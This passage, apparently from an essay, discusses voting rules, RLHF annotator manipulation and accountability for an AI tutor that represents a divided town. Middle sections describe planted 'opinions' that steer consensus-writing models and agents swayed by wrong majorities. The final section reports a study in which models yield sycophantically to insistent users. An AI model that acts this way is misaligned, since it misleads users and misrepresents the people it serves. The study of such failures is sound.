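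Dietrich and List prove that, for many sets of linked questions, people can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always gives consistent answers, treats people equally and is neutral between competing sets of answers. A district that holds separate votes on a constitution's principles could easily face this problem. Dietrich and List add that people may not use such an opportunity. Whether they do depends on how much they know about other people's views and whether they care about being truthful.

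### Training methods that discourage lying

The standard reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, so X's trick would work there too if its members chose B over C whenever they compared the two. An and Du warn that annotators act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their judgments, so publishing the rule could make manipulation more likely. Having a jury rank the answers first doesn't avoid the problem, because *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) gives a similar impossibility result for rules that produce a whole ranking.

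Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two methods designed for annotators with different preferences can both reward lying. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone. In the town, a parent who wanted A might pretend to care enormously about short sentences because A had the shortest ones.

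A training method that removes every incentive to lie can guarantee very little satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any such method can be turned into a voting rule that also leaves no incentive to lie. Such a rule must either let one fixed person decide or always choose from the same two options. That person's favourite may be terrible for everyone else, and the two options may be ones that nobody values. With $k$ annotators, the method can therefore guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction, which is one percent for the town's hundred people. More data doesn't improve this worst case.

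One proposed compromise estimates how much each person cares about each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and makes cautious assumptions where the data are thin. The most a person can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve it.

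The guarantee requires that the model can combine the features in any proportions. A tutor limited to a hundred words can't do this, because saying more about the majority's account leaves less room for the dissent. As before, the median would also follow X on every feature that divides the town into its two camps.

Another approach is to charge people for their influence. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a scheme in which each person pays for the loss that their report causes to others. A parent who changed the answer from C to A would cover everyone else's loss, so lying wouldn't benefit them. But if all sixty members of X exaggerate together, A would still win if any one of them dropped out, so no individual has changed the result and nobody pays. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also mentions older schemes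 that pay people for honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. Either kind of payment is hard to justify in a public school, especially if richer families could afford more influence.

### Control over prompts, candidates and voters

The people who run the process can change the result in simpler ways, without twenty-one allies. The table assumes that Y strongly dislikes A and that everyone reports honestly.

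| Who acts | What they change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the weights for an ideal blend | Raise X's weight from 60 to 72 percent | C changes to A |
| Whoever lists the answers for a Borda count | Leave out B | C changes to A |
| Whoever registers voters for a Borda count | Register only 29 of Y's members | C changes to A |
| Whoever registers voters for the Schulze method | Register only 39 of X's members | A changes to C |

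Some of these choices could look innocent. A district might register only parents who came to an evening meeting, or remove answer B because it seemed redundant. Publishing the list of answers and the rules for who may vote would let people object before the count.

Publishing a blend's weights is less informative, because a real persona's answers may not reflect them. The answers also depend on the prompt's wording, as Lee and colleagues found, so its writer could favour one side with a sentence that looks neutral.

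Designs that read free text also let participants and outsiders influence the model. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested a single agent that reads five others' opinions and then decides, much as a blended persona would. They instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such agents but did much worse when three of the five were wrong. Longer arguments for the wrong answer, and those from more capable models, also reduced accuracy more. Anthis and colleagues likewise found that wordier agents gain influence.

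Ko and colleagues used mostly older models and questions with correct answers, so their results don't apply directly to the town. An agent shouldn't rely on a majority to decide what a country's capital is, but following the wishes of sixty people may be its job. The effect of length is more troubling, because a parent who writes three paragraphs doesn't deserve more say than one who writes a sentence.

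Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks on models that write consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. An attacker can write an "opinion" meant to change how the model treats the other opinions, for example by amplifying one side or suppressing another. How well this worked depended on the group's balance of opinion and the style of argument. The defences included software to detect attacks, training to resist them, and converting opinions into a structured form before the model combines them. The same risk applies to digital twins, because false or manipulative text in a twin's records could change how it votes.

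Nobody can hide an instruction in a ranked ballot, because there are only six ways to rank three answers. But in a simulated vote, a model reads free text to predict the ballots and often to write the candidate answers. An attack at that stage could corrupt the result before the votes are counted. Letting real people vote on the finalists, as the Habermas Machine does, gives them a chance to reject a corrupted result.

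### Do people have a right to an equal vote?

How much these problems matter depends on why the district is asking people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension:** They apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time for.
- **Evidence:** They help the designers find out something, either a fact or what a community thinks.
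- **Authority:** They have some right to decide, because they represent the people the system affects.

These roles call for different annotators and different ways of weighting their judgments. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers should pick people who agree with them and overrule any mistakes. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 work in this category, partly because annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time were less likely to be selected. If annotators provide evidence about facts, the judgments of better-informed people should count for more. If they provide evidence about public opinion, the sample should resemble the public.

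People have a right to an equal vote only if they have authority over the decision. A school board that wants parents to extend its own judgment can ignore a parent who disagrees with it. A board that wants evidence about local opinion might count everyone equally to get an accurate estimate, but it could drop the survey if it found a better way to predict the answers. If the parents have authority, leaving one of them out wrongs that parent even if it doesn't change the result.

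Giving everyone an equal vote still leaves open which rule to use, because the Borda count and the veto core also treat every ballot alike. Coyne suggests starting with majority rule, particularly when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. That justification is weak in the town if X and Y divide the same way on every question about its past.

Coyne recommends settling political controversies by authority and questions of factual accuracy by evidence. The district could let parents vote on how the tutor presents the dispute, and rely on documents and historians for names and dates. But X and Y would probably disagree about which questions are factual, so someone would have to decide that too.

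This distinction also weakens the case for simulated voting. A simulated parent's ballot is only evidence of how the real parent would vote, so counting a hundred predictions equally doesn't mean a hundred people have decided. The parents would have more reason to accept the result if they had agreed to the arrangement and could overrule it.

Developers may also overstate how much authority they have given the public. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", in which a developer seems to hand over responsibility but keeps control. A district would be doing this if its staff wrote the persona's prompt and then described the persona's answers as the voice of the town.

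### What can people check?

Supporters of explicit rules often argue that people can check a vote but not a blend. Revel and Pénigaud argue that this matters for democracy because people can't properly consent to rules they don't understand. A vote also shows everyone that each person counts once, while a model that reads a hundred paragraphs offers no such assurance. Revel and Pénigaud rate opinion polls and Polis as interpretable, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice as somewhat interpretable, and a model's direct synthesis as not interpretable.

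The middle rating seems right. Anyone with the hundred simulated ballots can add them up and confirm the winner, but the total doesn't show that the model got ten of Y's ballots wrong or never wrote answer D. The district could show each parent their predicted ballot, though few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written. It could also publish every candidate the model wrote and let parents add their own.

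A blend can be more open to inspection than its critics suggest. The district could publish the prompt, the weights, the model version and, with permission, the parents' statements. If it saved the exact settings and removed the randomness, an outsider with access to the model could repeat the process. The district could also ask the model to explain its answer, but Revel and Pénigaud warn against relying on these explanations, because models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

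Changing the inputs is a better test. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes linking each clause of a group statement to the contributions that influenced it. To check a link, the system removes a contribution, rewrites the clause and measures the change. A parent could then see whether their paragraph made a difference by itself. But if forty parents wrote much the same thing, removing any one paragraph might change nothing, even if the forty together had decided the answer. The district should therefore also try removing whole groups of similar paragraphs.

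Zaghouani adds ways to act on what people find. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them and ask for alternative wordings, and under-represented groups would be allowed more challenges. If a fifth of active participants objected to a statement, the organisers would have to reconsider it. In the town that would take twenty people, so Y could do it without X's help. Nobody has tested the full proposal, but it could work with either a blend or a vote. Zaghouani also warns that institutions may publish such information for show without responding to complaints. Tracing clauses to individuals could also make people less candid, particularly in a town where neighbours recognise each other's opinions.

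Explicit rules still make it easier to check whether an error changed the result. A parent who finds ten wrong ballots can correct them, recount and show whether the winner changes. A parent who finds that the persona's prompt misdescribes Y can get the prompt corrected, but if the answer then changes, the cause might be either the correction or the model's sensitivity to wording. A parent who thinks the model gave Y's reasons too little weight has no agreed way to show what answer the right weight would have produced.

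Parents might not notice what they lose by choosing a blend. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in one study of generative social choice liked the statements from the more elaborate procedure about as much as those a model wrote directly. So the case for a stated rule can't depend only on whether people like its results.

### Is consensus the right aim?

Zaghouani summarises Alessandro Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus conflicts with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Zaghouani also describes other critics' worry that consensus-seeking systems replace political choices with well-optimised text. People may endorse a statement because it leaves out what they were arguing about.

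Voting answers part of this objection, because it can pick a winner without consensus. After a vote of sixty to forty, nobody has to pretend that the town agrees, and the losers can use the count to argue for another vote. Revel and Pénigaud think it is more dangerous to claim that a system has found exactly what the people want, because anyone who disagrees then seems to oppose the people. People are more likely to make this mistake with a blended persona than with a vote, because the persona gives one answer for the whole town and shows no count.

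A model can also report disagreement instead of hiding it. Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line naming the remaining conflicts. For the tutor, that would mean something like C, so the district would still need to give X a reason for choosing it.

### When the tutor agrees with everyone

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that a model can represent a population fairly overall and still tell each user what they want to hear. Suppose the town chooses C and the tutor gives it to everyone. A pupil from X calls the dissenters liars, and the tutor drops the dissent. A pupil from Y calls the majority's account propaganda, and the tutor drops that instead. Both accounts still appear across the conversations, but neither pupil has to think about the account they rejected.

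To test for this, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a disputed claim and then insists on it without giving any new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 percent of them, and GPT-4o in 81.4 percent of a smaller set of 100. Three annotators from outside the research team judged that only 18.4 percent of Claude's changes and 11.2 percent of GPT-4o's had good reasons behind them. The models kept their positions more often when the claim was about a checkable fact.

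This was a small study of two models that are now old, and real pupils may not push as hard as the scripted users did. The study also doesn't show that developers should give up on voting or blending, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that developers still need ways to combine people's views. The district could instruct the tutor to keep both accounts in its answer unless a pupil gives a good reason to change it.

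The district would then have to decide what counts as a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring depends on the standards of the people who apply it. A child in Y might repeat what a great-grandmother saw, which Y's parents would call evidence and X's parents would call a family story. Parents could settle some of these cases in advance. The district could also test the tutor by having people from both groups argue with it, since its first answer alone wouldn't reveal the problem.
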